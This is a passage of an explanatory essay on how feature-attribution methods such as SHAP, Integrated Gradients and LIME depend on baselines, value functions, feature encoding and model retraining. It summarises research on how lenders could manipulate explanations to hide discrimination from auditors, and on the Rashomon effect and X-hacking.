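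Srinivas and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. Networks trained with little or no penalty reacted more strongly to random changes off the surface than to changes along it. As the penalty grew, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. A heavy enough penalty reduced both, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a separately trained image generator, which provided an independent estimate of the real density. The similarity rose with the penalty and peaked at an intermediate strength. They have not fully proved that robust training must behave this way for deep networks.

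The mechanism is exact for linear models, as the bank's example shows. The weights $(0.9,\ 0.1 + 0.4\lambda,\ -\lambda)$ give every real applicant the same score whatever $\lambda$ is. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, selects the smallest of these vectors, which has $\lambda \approx -0.034$ and weights of about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, the same as the projection gave. A bank that trained its model with a light penalty of this kind would end up close to these weights without intending to, and its gradient would show the reliance on gender. Its approvals and refusals would be the same as those of the bank that chose $\lambda = 1000$.

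## Settings of the method that the model does not fix

A lender can also change an attribution by choosing a different baseline, without altering the model. Suppose a score rises by 1 for every £10,000 of income and an applicant earns £30,000. The applicant's income contributes +1 compared with a baseline income of £20,000, and −2 compared with a baseline of £50,000.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that when the baseline is a whole population, the SHAP value of feature $j$ in a linear model is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$. Here $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient in the model, $x_j$ is the applicant's value, and $\mu_j$ is the population average, which depends on whom the lender counts as the population. If the applicant's value lies between the averages of two candidate populations, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of the SHAP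 value.

### Choosing a baseline

An explicit baseline can be an advantage because it "states the question being asked", in the words of *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026). Comparing a refused applicant with the average applicant addresses why they scored below average, while comparing them with someone who barely passed addresses why they were refused the loan. Both questions are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell which question was asked.

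Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, recommend choosing a baseline that suits the audience. An applicant who was refused a loan probably wants to hear about things they can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma, and not about their age. The lender can therefore choose a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant can't change. Those features then get an attribution of zero, because switching them from the baseline's value to the applicant's changes nothing.

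This is good advice for recourse, but it could cause an audit to miss discrimination, since age, sex and ethnicity are also things an applicant can't change. In the loan model $f = \min(x_1, x_2) - x_3$, the refused applicant lives in the flagged postcode. If the baseline applicant lives there too, the postcode's attribution is zero, even though removing the flag would raise the score from 1 to 2 and get the applicant approved.

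In images, the same rule means that Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, so a black baseline hides the black parts of an object, and likewise for white. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the effect of changing only the baseline, using 500 ImageNet photographs and one 18-layer network. On DiffID, a measure of attribution quality where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's proposed method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

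One common response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines sampled from a reference distribution, usually the data. This keeps any single baseline from mattering much, but someone still has to choose the distribution, as lenders do when they pick a comparison group for US refusal notices.

Averaging the attributions from several baselines is also different from averaging the baselines and computing one attribution. If a tenth of applicants live in the flagged postcode, the average applicant has a flag of 0.1, though every real applicant has 0 or 1. A non-linear model's output at that point may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

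### Drawing missing features with or without the known ones

With a population as the baseline, there are two standard ways to fill in the missing features when computing $v(S)$, the model's output with only the features in $S$ known. Interventional Shapley values (also called marginal) draw the missing features from the population without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

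Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the randomly drawn missing ones. Conditional Shapley values draw the missing features only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

If a person is 1.90 metres tall and their weight is missing, the interventional calculation uses the weights of everyone in the population, and the conditional one uses the weights of people who are 1.90 metres tall. The two calculations agree if the features are independent, but this is rare.

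The gap is widest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, both have mean 0, and the input to be explained is $(1, 1)$. The three models below give the same output on every input that can occur.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_2$ | 1 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $101x_1 - 100x_2$ | 1 | (101, −100) | (1/2, 1/2) |

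The models are linear and the means are zero, so each feature's interventional value is its coefficient times 1. For the conditional values, $v$ is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when either is known, because knowing one determines the other. The feature added first therefore gets 1 and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half, for any model that agrees with these three on the data.

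Neither column is satisfactory. The interventional values correctly describe each formula, but they depend on the model's outputs at inputs that never occur, such as $(1, -1)$, so no amount of data could show whether those outputs are sensible. The conditional values avoid such inputs, but they give $x_2$ half the credit in a model that does not use it. Projecting the gradient onto the data's tangent directions gives the same even split.

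Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's sex and $x_2$ is their title, and the lender's formula uses only the title. The interventional value for sex is zero because the formula doesn't use sex, even if it refuses women because of their titles. The conditional value for sex is not zero, but it would be the same if the formula used sex directly, so an auditor can't use it to tell which of the two the lender used.

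A method can draw the missing features "without regard to the known ones" in two ways, either together from one real person or separately from different people. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model outputs the product $x_1 x_2$, and the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately, so the attributions for the input $(1, 1)$ add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

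### The dispute over which to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which assumes that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with interventional expectations instead.

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that someone is tall, we also expect them to be heavier, but typing a larger height into a program doesn't change the weight we entered. An attribution is supposed to measure what an input does to the program's output, so they argue that it should be calculated by setting values, which causal theory calls intervention. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. We can set those numbers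 freely, so the calculation requires no knowledge of how height and weight affect each other in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi also reject conditional values, for reasons closer to the Shapley axioms. One axiom is that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. With conditional expectations, this holds for $v$ but not for the model, because a feature the model does not use can still change $v$ by carrying information about one it does use. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

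Sundararajan and Najmi also found that these values can depend on trivial details of the data. If no other patient in the data exactly shares any of a patient's ten measurements, knowing any one of them narrows the data to that patient. $v$ then equals the model's full output, so every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features got identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches fixes this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear rule for choosing this threshold.

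This second objection applies to the crudest way of estimating conditional values. *RelShap* (2026) lists several better estimators, including a Gaussian approximation, a Gaussian copula and an empirical version, but the choice among them is one more setting that the model doesn't fix. A lender who reports conditional values can't alter them by changing the model's behaviour on impossible applicants, but can try several estimators and choose which one to use.

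Sundararajan and Najmi themselves prefer a single explicit baseline, with a random one as a fallback when no baseline is compelling. They prove that, for a fixed baseline, their version of the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms. They also correct Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which leaves out the symmetry axiom as redundant. Without that axiom, a method could always add the features in one fixed order and still satisfy the remaining conditions. In the loan example, where the baseline was the typical applicant, such a method would give income an attribution of −1 if it came before savings and −3 if it came after.

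In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional value stayed similar. For an auditor worried about hidden discrimination, this is the strongest argument for conditional values.

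In their other main experiment, they generated data in which 20 features normally agree with one another, apart from noise, and made outliers by setting the first five features to disagree with the rest. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Interventional values failed because they mix features from different records, which creates new outliers, so the detector's outputs on the mixtures are little evidence of why it flagged the original record.

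A third result can support either side. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The conditional values of the original forest matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug to a subset. They consider this a merit because the values show which features carry information about the outcome. But the values are irrelevant to someone who wants to know what this particular forest does with its inputs, because they could also come from training other forests.

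The two camps are largely answering different questions. Interventional values suit an engineer debugging a formula, and conditional values suit someone asking what a feature reveals about the output. Both are called SHAP, which is a problem in practice. Sarpong and Commey endorse the advice that anyone reporting Shapley attributions should name the version.

Practitioners have not settled on either conditional or interventional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values "standard", but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for tree-based models, default to interventional ones. Jullum and colleagues (2025) provide conditional values in their software package *shapr* because they consider interventional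 ones misleading when features depend heavily on each other.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differed only in what they put in place of a missing feature. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, some with no explanation as a control. None of the eight versions improved the analysts' performance, so usefulness to the people reading the explanations did not settle which version to choose. Yet explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. An analyst's confidence in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that its settings were well chosen.

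### Off-data inputs and attempts at a middle way

*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone with a reason to tamper with a model can exploit its behaviour on inputs that never occur. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look quite unlike real data. A model can therefore discriminate against real people without discriminating on the artificial inputs, and the attribution will reflect its behaviour on the artificial inputs.

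They tested this with LIME on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records that researchers often use to study how to predict reoffending. Their classifier decided purely by race. After the manipulation it made the same predictions, but LIME's attributions shifted to an irrelevant feature in every case. The experiment covered only LIME, but Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, confirmed that interventional Shapley values have the same weakness, on COMPAS and on a second dataset about crime in US communities.

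Conditional values resist this attack because they never use the artificial inputs, but they still spread credit across correlated features. Several groups have looked for a method with neither fault. Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that outputs at implausible inputs have little effect. However, the attribution then explains this product instead of the model. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains a factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model exactly. The product therefore depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, gets an attribution of zero.

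Taufiq and colleagues' own proposal, ManifoldShap, draws missing features as the interventional method does but discards any draw that falls outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\big],$$

where $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets those features and does not merely observe them. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ have no effect on the result. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values of $v$ differ by at most $\delta$ as well.

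In one test, the true model was $x_1$, and $x_2$ was an unused feature with a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. The model was then altered outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data, which left its measured error at zero, and attributions were calculated for 500 points. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked $x_2$ first.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
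| Conditional | more than 30% | more than about 10% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

ManifoldShap was slightly less accurate on the unaltered model but had the smallest error of the methods on the altered one. On COMPAS and the communities data, it ranked race first for most people when the classifier used only race, and it never ranked the decoy features first. Interventional and conditional values both ranked the decoys first more often than race. The test favoured ManifoldShap, though, because the manipulation started exactly where the chosen region ended. A real auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where the manipulation started, and *RelShap* cautions that the explanations may depend on the quality of that estimate.

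The size of the region is also a setting. As the region grows, the values approach the interventional ones and become easier to manipulate, while a smaller region makes them reflect less of what the model does with its inputs. The definition also requires the explained input to lie inside the region, so if the region holds 99.9% of the data, the most unusual applicants, one in a thousand, get no attribution.

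ManifoldShap can distinguish two features only if they differ in some realistic inputs, so it cannot distinguish exact duplicates. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or both −1, with equal probability, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only those two cases. If we set $x_1 = 1$ and discard unrealistic draws, only $x_2 = 1$ remains. All three models in the earlier table then get $(1/2, 1/2)$, as they do with conditional values.

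In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) instead use knowledge of how the features affect one another. If higher income leads to higher savings, income gets credit for both its direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through savings. The attributions then describe the world as well as the program, but they depend on causal assumptions that can't be derived from the model and that two analysts may disagree about.

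### Choosing the people in the background sample

Even when everyone agrees on interventional values and a population, someone still has to choose a sample, because running the model against every member of a large population is slow. Some SHAP tools use 100 randomly chosen records when the background data contain more than that.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) examines what a company could do if it supplied the sample. In the paper's scenario, an auditor finds that a model gives two groups different average scores. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate differences between the groups and not from the sensitive feature itself. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to split the gap among the features, comparing people from one group with a background of people from the other. For privacy reasons the company hands over only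 a few hundred records, but the auditor has the model's scores for everyone and can check that the sample's scores look typical.

A small example shows why that check is not enough. Let the score be income plus savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, minus a penalty of 2 for anyone who lives in a flagged postcode and earns less than £30,000. An applicant from that postcode has £20,000 of each and scores $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$. Two people from elsewhere both score 7:

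| Background person | Income | Savings | Postcode's attribution | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | £50,000 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| B | £50,000 | £20,000 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

When SHAP compares the applicant with A, who also has a low income, it attributes the whole penalty to the postcode. When it compares the applicant with B, who differs in both income and postcode, it splits the penalty evenly between the two features, because the penalty applies only when both are present. A company can therefore halve the postcode's attribution by filling the sample with people like B, without changing the sample's scores.

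The trick depends on the interaction between the two features. If the model just subtracted 2 for the postcode, the postcode's attribution would be −2 relative to anyone from outside it, whichever sample the company chose. Completeness also limits the company, because the attributions must add up to the gap between the group averages, which the auditor knows. Any part of the gap no longer attributed to the sensitive feature must therefore be attributed to other features, which helps a company that claims income explains the gap.

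Laberge and colleagues searched for samples that made the sensitive feature's attribution small but whose scores stayed close to the population's. They ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with samples of 200 records. The median reduction in the attribution was about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and about 50% on the census and communities data, where the most successful attack reached 90%. In one census example, gender moved from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. The auditor's statistical tests, which wrongly flagged an honest sample at most 5% of the time, consistently failed to detect the fraud.

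Drawing many random samples and keeping the best one worked less well in the same amount of time, because random samples of this size mostly produce similar results. The attack covers only interventional values, and it requires that the company choose the records and that the auditor compare only scores. In the small example, an auditor who checked the incomes would see that the sample contained only people like B.

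### Changing how the features are written down

A feature attribution also depends on how the features are represented. Age can be a number or a set of bands, and ethnicity can have eight categories or two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much such choices matter on two sets of US census records from Virginia. They used boosted trees to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000 in one set (46,144 people) and whether a person had public health coverage in the other (25,524 people).

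In the first set of experiments, they retrained the model for each encoding. Replacing exact ages with 5 or 10 bands moved age by as many as 20 places in the feature rankings for some people. (The income data had only 8 features, but the rankings were longer because each category of a categorical feature counted as a separate column.) Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. These results combine the effects of changing the encoding and changing the model. A model given only broad age bands may really depend less on age, in which case a lower attribution is correct.

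A new encoding is more worrying when the model is fixed and only the explanation uses the encoding. Suppose a linear score rises by 0.1 for each year of age and the average age is 45. A 30-year-old's age contributes $0.1 \times (30 - 45) = -1.5$. If the explanation replaces every age under 50 with the median of that band, say 38, and the average stays at 45, the contribution shrinks to $0.1 \times (38 - 45) = -0.7$. That is correct for a 38-year-old, but not for the 30-year-old the lender refused.

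For one person in the income data, Hwang and colleagues show that this kind of change, with 12 age bands, cut the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. They then used an optimizer to choose band boundaries that would push age down the rankings, and this generally worked better than bands of equal width. For race, they merged categories. On the health-coverage data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

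It is less clear whether these attacks left the model unchanged. Hwang and colleagues describe their experiments as keeping the model fixed and changing only the explainer's inputs, but in their formal account of the attack, the model always trains on the transformed feature. Some outputs did change. With two age bands on the income data, the attributions still added up to the original decision in 88.6% of cases, so about one explanation in nine implied the wrong decision. With seven bands, the figure was 94.6%. It was at least 98% for the race encodings, which are the more serious threat because an auditor who checked explanations against decisions would find few discrepancies.

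Conditional values also depend on how the data are encoded, because a feature shares credit with its copies. In the earlier example, the model is $x_1$ and the data contain one duplicate of it. If eight more copies are added, knowing any one of the ten columns reveals the rest, so they share the credit equally and the attribution of $x_1$ falls from a half to a tenth. The model, its outputs and the original columns are unchanged. A lender could use this to lower sex in a ranking of features by recording several near-copies of it, such as title, even if the model used none of these copies.

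Interventional values don't have this weakness, because they give unused copies zero. An auditor using conditional values can avoid it by treating all the copies as a single feature, which then gets the full credit of 1. Hwang and colleagues do something similar for race by adding up the attributions of its separate category columns. Those columns are easy to find because they come from one question on the census form, but an auditor may have to search the data for a column that happens to duplicate sex.

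## Equally accurate models that give different attributions

A lender may get a different attribution just by training the same kind of model again, without tampering with the model or changing the attribution method's settings. Training involves random choices, and there are often many almost equally good models it could produce.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman was already concerned with attribution, since models that fitted the data equally well could give the features different importance. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, take their formal definition from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019). Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a measure of average error $L$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$,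 the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}.$$

The reference is usually the best model found so far, and in practice people measure $L$ on held-out data. Fisher and colleagues used the set to work out how much a feature's importance can vary among good models. Models in the set need only have similar average errors, so their predictions for a particular person may differ.

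### Why correlated features trade places

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and the two features each have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model has weights $(1, 1)$ and a mean squared error of 1. If we move an amount $\delta$ of weight from the second feature to the first, each prediction changes by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, and the error rises by

$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2(1 - \rho)\,\delta^2,$$

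where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. With $\rho = 0.98$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the rise is 0.01. The weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ are therefore each only 1% worse than the best, and they rank the features in opposite orders. If the features were uncorrelated, the same tolerance would allow a shift of only 0.07.

The signs of the attributions can change too. A tolerance of 6% allows both the weights $(2.2, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 2.2)$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the interventional Shapley values equal the weights, so each feature counts in favour of the outcome in one model and against it in the other.

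Retraining can produce a different model from this set because the starting weights, the order of the data and the sample of rows all affect where training stops. Without some such source of variation, retraining produces the same model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that builds models out of decision trees. When every tree used all the rows and columns, the random seed had no effect and all 50 rankings of the features were identical. When they instead gave each model a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons.

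### A ranking that suits every good model

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when the features are correlated:

- It matches every model, so that whenever a model gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- It stays the same whichever good model training happens to produce.
- It is total, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. (They call this "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness rule for attributions.)

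The attributions here are overall scores for a model, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. The theorem's one premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model $f$ gives $j$ the larger attribution and some other model $f'$ gives $k$ the larger one.

To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is total, it puts one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is the same for all models, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ the larger attribution, so a ranking that matches $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts $k$ above $j$, the same argument with $f$ gives a contradiction.

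The result depends almost entirely on its premise, which a symmetry argument supports. Suppose swapping columns $j$ and $k$ would leave their statistical relationship to everything else unchanged. Then any model that relies more on $j$ can be turned into one that relies more on $k$, with the same expected error, by swapping the two columns in its input. If the training procedure treats the columns symmetrically and never produces exact ties, each feature ranks higher in half of all runs, so any fixed total ranking is wrong about that pair for half the models.

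Two features of exactly equal importance can swap ranks even when they are uncorrelated. In the linear example, a shift of 0.07 is enough. So zero correlation doesn't quite escape the theorem, although Caraker and colleagues list it as one of the few ways to do so. Correlation increases the difference in importance that retraining can overturn. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects was enough to stop the reversals. With a correlation of 0.99, the order still changed 48% of the time when the difference was 1.0. The results in between are less settled, because for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one of their tables and zero in another.

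### How far boosted trees favour one feature

The theorem doesn't specify how large the differences are. For gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how unequally a model treats two equally informative features.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors the previous ones left. If the first tree splits the data on $x_1$, it uses up most of what $x_2$ could have contributed, because only a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance of $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$. Under their assumptions, a model with $T$ trees splits on the two features this many times:

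$$n_1 = \frac{T}{2 - \rho^2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{(1 - \rho^2)\,T}{2 - \rho^2}.$$

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, that is 84 splits on $x_1$ and 16 on $x_2$. If attributions are proportional to splits, their ratio is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2} \approx 5.26.$$

Splits in real boosted trees are less lopsided than the formula predicts. At the same correlation, Caraker and colleagues measured split ratios from 1.3, for trees three levels deep, to 2.5, for trees ten levels deep. The formula assumes that the first feature's splits extract all of its information, but a single split only separates high values from low ones. They correct for this by replacing $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$. For trees with one split each, the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.95, close to the measured 1.99. Attributions are also only roughly proportional to splits. The SHAP value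 per split varied between features by about 35% for one-split trees and 66% for deeper ones.

The ratio is different for other kinds of model. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, which grows its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees increases. The ranking can still change from run to run, because even a ratio of 1.01 ranks one feature above the other.

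Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The ranking theorem follows from its premise alone, while the full set of 305 theorems, which includes the ratio, uses 16 axioms. The check exposed two contradictions in their original axioms, which they repaired. The check establishes that the ratio follows from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether real boosted trees obey them. The split counts show that these trees do so only loosely.

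### How often the order changes

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the more common order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

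The 68% is the share of datasets in which the survey counted at least one correlated pair as unstable, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction wrongly describes it as the share in which the "most important feature" changes. The survey's test can also err in both directions. With 20 models, it often misses a pair that takes its less common order in close to 10% of models, which is why the paper calls the figure a conservative lower bound. But by the paper's own calculation, a pair that does so in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of being counted. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of counting at least one would be about 79%. This may partly explain why datasets with many features look so unstable.

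Highly correlated features don't always change order in importance. In a set of loans from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, and the order stayed the same. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order changed about 48% of the time.

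In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated kinds of income and 25 models, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the refused applicants. The most common change was between salary and bonus.

The models behind these figures may make different predictions. Spieker and colleagues came closer to comparing models that make the same predictions. Their models identify which object in a driving scene caused a car's action. They trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 116 graph neural networks, of which they kept the 32 that performed well enough. They then used SHAP to rank about 40 features for each model and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement among them.

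| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Models that correctly picked the same object still ranked the features very differently. Agreement between the rankings (W) was higher for correct predictions, but this may be partly because fewer models enter each comparison, and W tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings.

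Spieker and colleagues also report, more reassuringly, that the boosted trees largely agreed on the top features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but their version assumes that models would agree by chance on whether a feature is at the top half the time. Models that each picked one top feature at random out of 42 would score about 0.9, because they would agree that most features weren't at the top. The high values for short lists are therefore weak evidence that the models agree on the top features.

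In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time, and compared only models that predicted the same class for the same input. On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the models' top features more than changing the order of the data or which units were randomly dropped during training. The differences were smaller on images. The size of the Rashomon set was a poor guide to disagreement, because changing the initial weights often produced fewer models within the tolerance, but their attributions had less in common.

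You also can't tell where models' attributions will disagree from where their predictions disagree. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) attribute this conclusion to Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. A lender, for example, could not find the applicants with unstable explanations just by looking for those whose decisions change when the model is retrained.

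On some datasets, similarly accurate models show little of this disagreement. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models of six kinds to predict California house prices and another 85 to predict red wine quality, then kept those with errors within 15% of the best. When they compared pairs of the remaining models, SHAP gave the two models different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and LIME did so in 3% or less. However, the datasets have only 8 and 11 features, and only boosted trees and forests met the error threshold. Agreeing on the top feature is also much easier than agreeing on a whole ranking.

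### Should different models have the same ranking?

If one model gives income a weight of 1.5 and another gives it 0.5, their attributions should differ. A method that returned the same ranking for both would be wrong about at least one of them. Caraker and colleagues accept this, writing that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model and that a fixed model has a fixed ranking.

So the theorem applies to claims that go beyond a single model. Someone who trains one model on the breast cancer data and reports that perimeter predicts malignancy better than area is making a claim about tumours, and a model trained with another seed might well have supported the opposite claim. The theorem also applies to claims about what a lender's training procedure tends to favour.

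But Caraker and colleagues go further and describe audits that use SHAP to look for proxy discrimination as coin flips. This confuses the question of which model the lender ends up with with the question of what that model relies on. Chance may decide the first, but an auditor who examines the deployed model is asking the second. If a retrained version relies on postcode instead of income, a different finding is correct. Similarly, an applicant is entitled to know why the model that rejected them did so, whatever other equally accurate models would have done. A lender that retrains every month could still give identical applicants different reasons in May and June. Both reasons would be accurate, but the applicants could fairly complain about the difference.

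Differences in attribution may not always reflect differences in behaviour. When two models in the housing and wine experiments had different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to its own top feature. With SHAP, this was not true in 76% of such cases for housing and 66% for wine. They suspect that the attribution method causes many of the disagreements. The check is not decisive, because it shifts a feature by a fixed amount while SHAP compares it with a baseline, and a model can respond differently to the two.

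How much the attributions differ between models depends on whether they are interventional or conditional values. Consider the two models with weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$, the input $(1, 1)$ and normally distributed features. The interventional values equal the weights. The conditional values are about $(1.01, 0.99)$ for the first model and $(0.99, 1.01)$ for the second, because they divide credit almost equally between features that are near-copies. The order still reverses, so the theorem still holds, but each conditional value changes by only about 0.02 between models. A ranking doesn't show how small this change is, because it is the same whether one feature leads by 0.02 or by 1.

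Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to conditional values when two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. This is correct for rankings. But their supporting experiment used the interventional mode of a standard SHAP package, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't measure how stable conditional values are.

### Choosing a model for its attribution

If retraining produces different attributions by accident, someone can also retrain until they get the attribution they want. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. An X-hacker tries many models and reports an accurate one with the desired explanation. They don't have to edit a model or feed it strange inputs, and every step can look like ordinary practice.

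They tested this on 23 public classification datasets. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline, noted its most important feature according to SHAP, and looked for a model that was at least as accurate but did not have that feature in its top three. They called a model defensible if it met the accuracy requirement.

In the first experiment, Sharma and colleagues ran a standard automated machine learning program for an hour on each dataset, trying different models and settings without considering explanations. For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models displaced the feature. For roughly another third, nearly all of them did, so an analyst could get the new ranking without looking for it.

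The second experiment guided the search toward models with high accuracy and a low SHAP value for the target feature. Within an hour, the search found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of these took less than six minutes each, including a breast cancer dataset that took 3 seconds, and the other, a credit dataset, took 55 minutes. Searches of 12 hours covered the top four features of every dataset, 92 in all. For 20 of these features, neither a guided nor a random search found a defensible model.

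An analyst could also choose the direction of an effect. In data on heart disease, the baseline model and some others showed a positive relationship or none between height and its SHAP value, but several more accurate models showed a negative one. The analyst could publish one of those as evidence that height protects against heart disease and leave out the rest.

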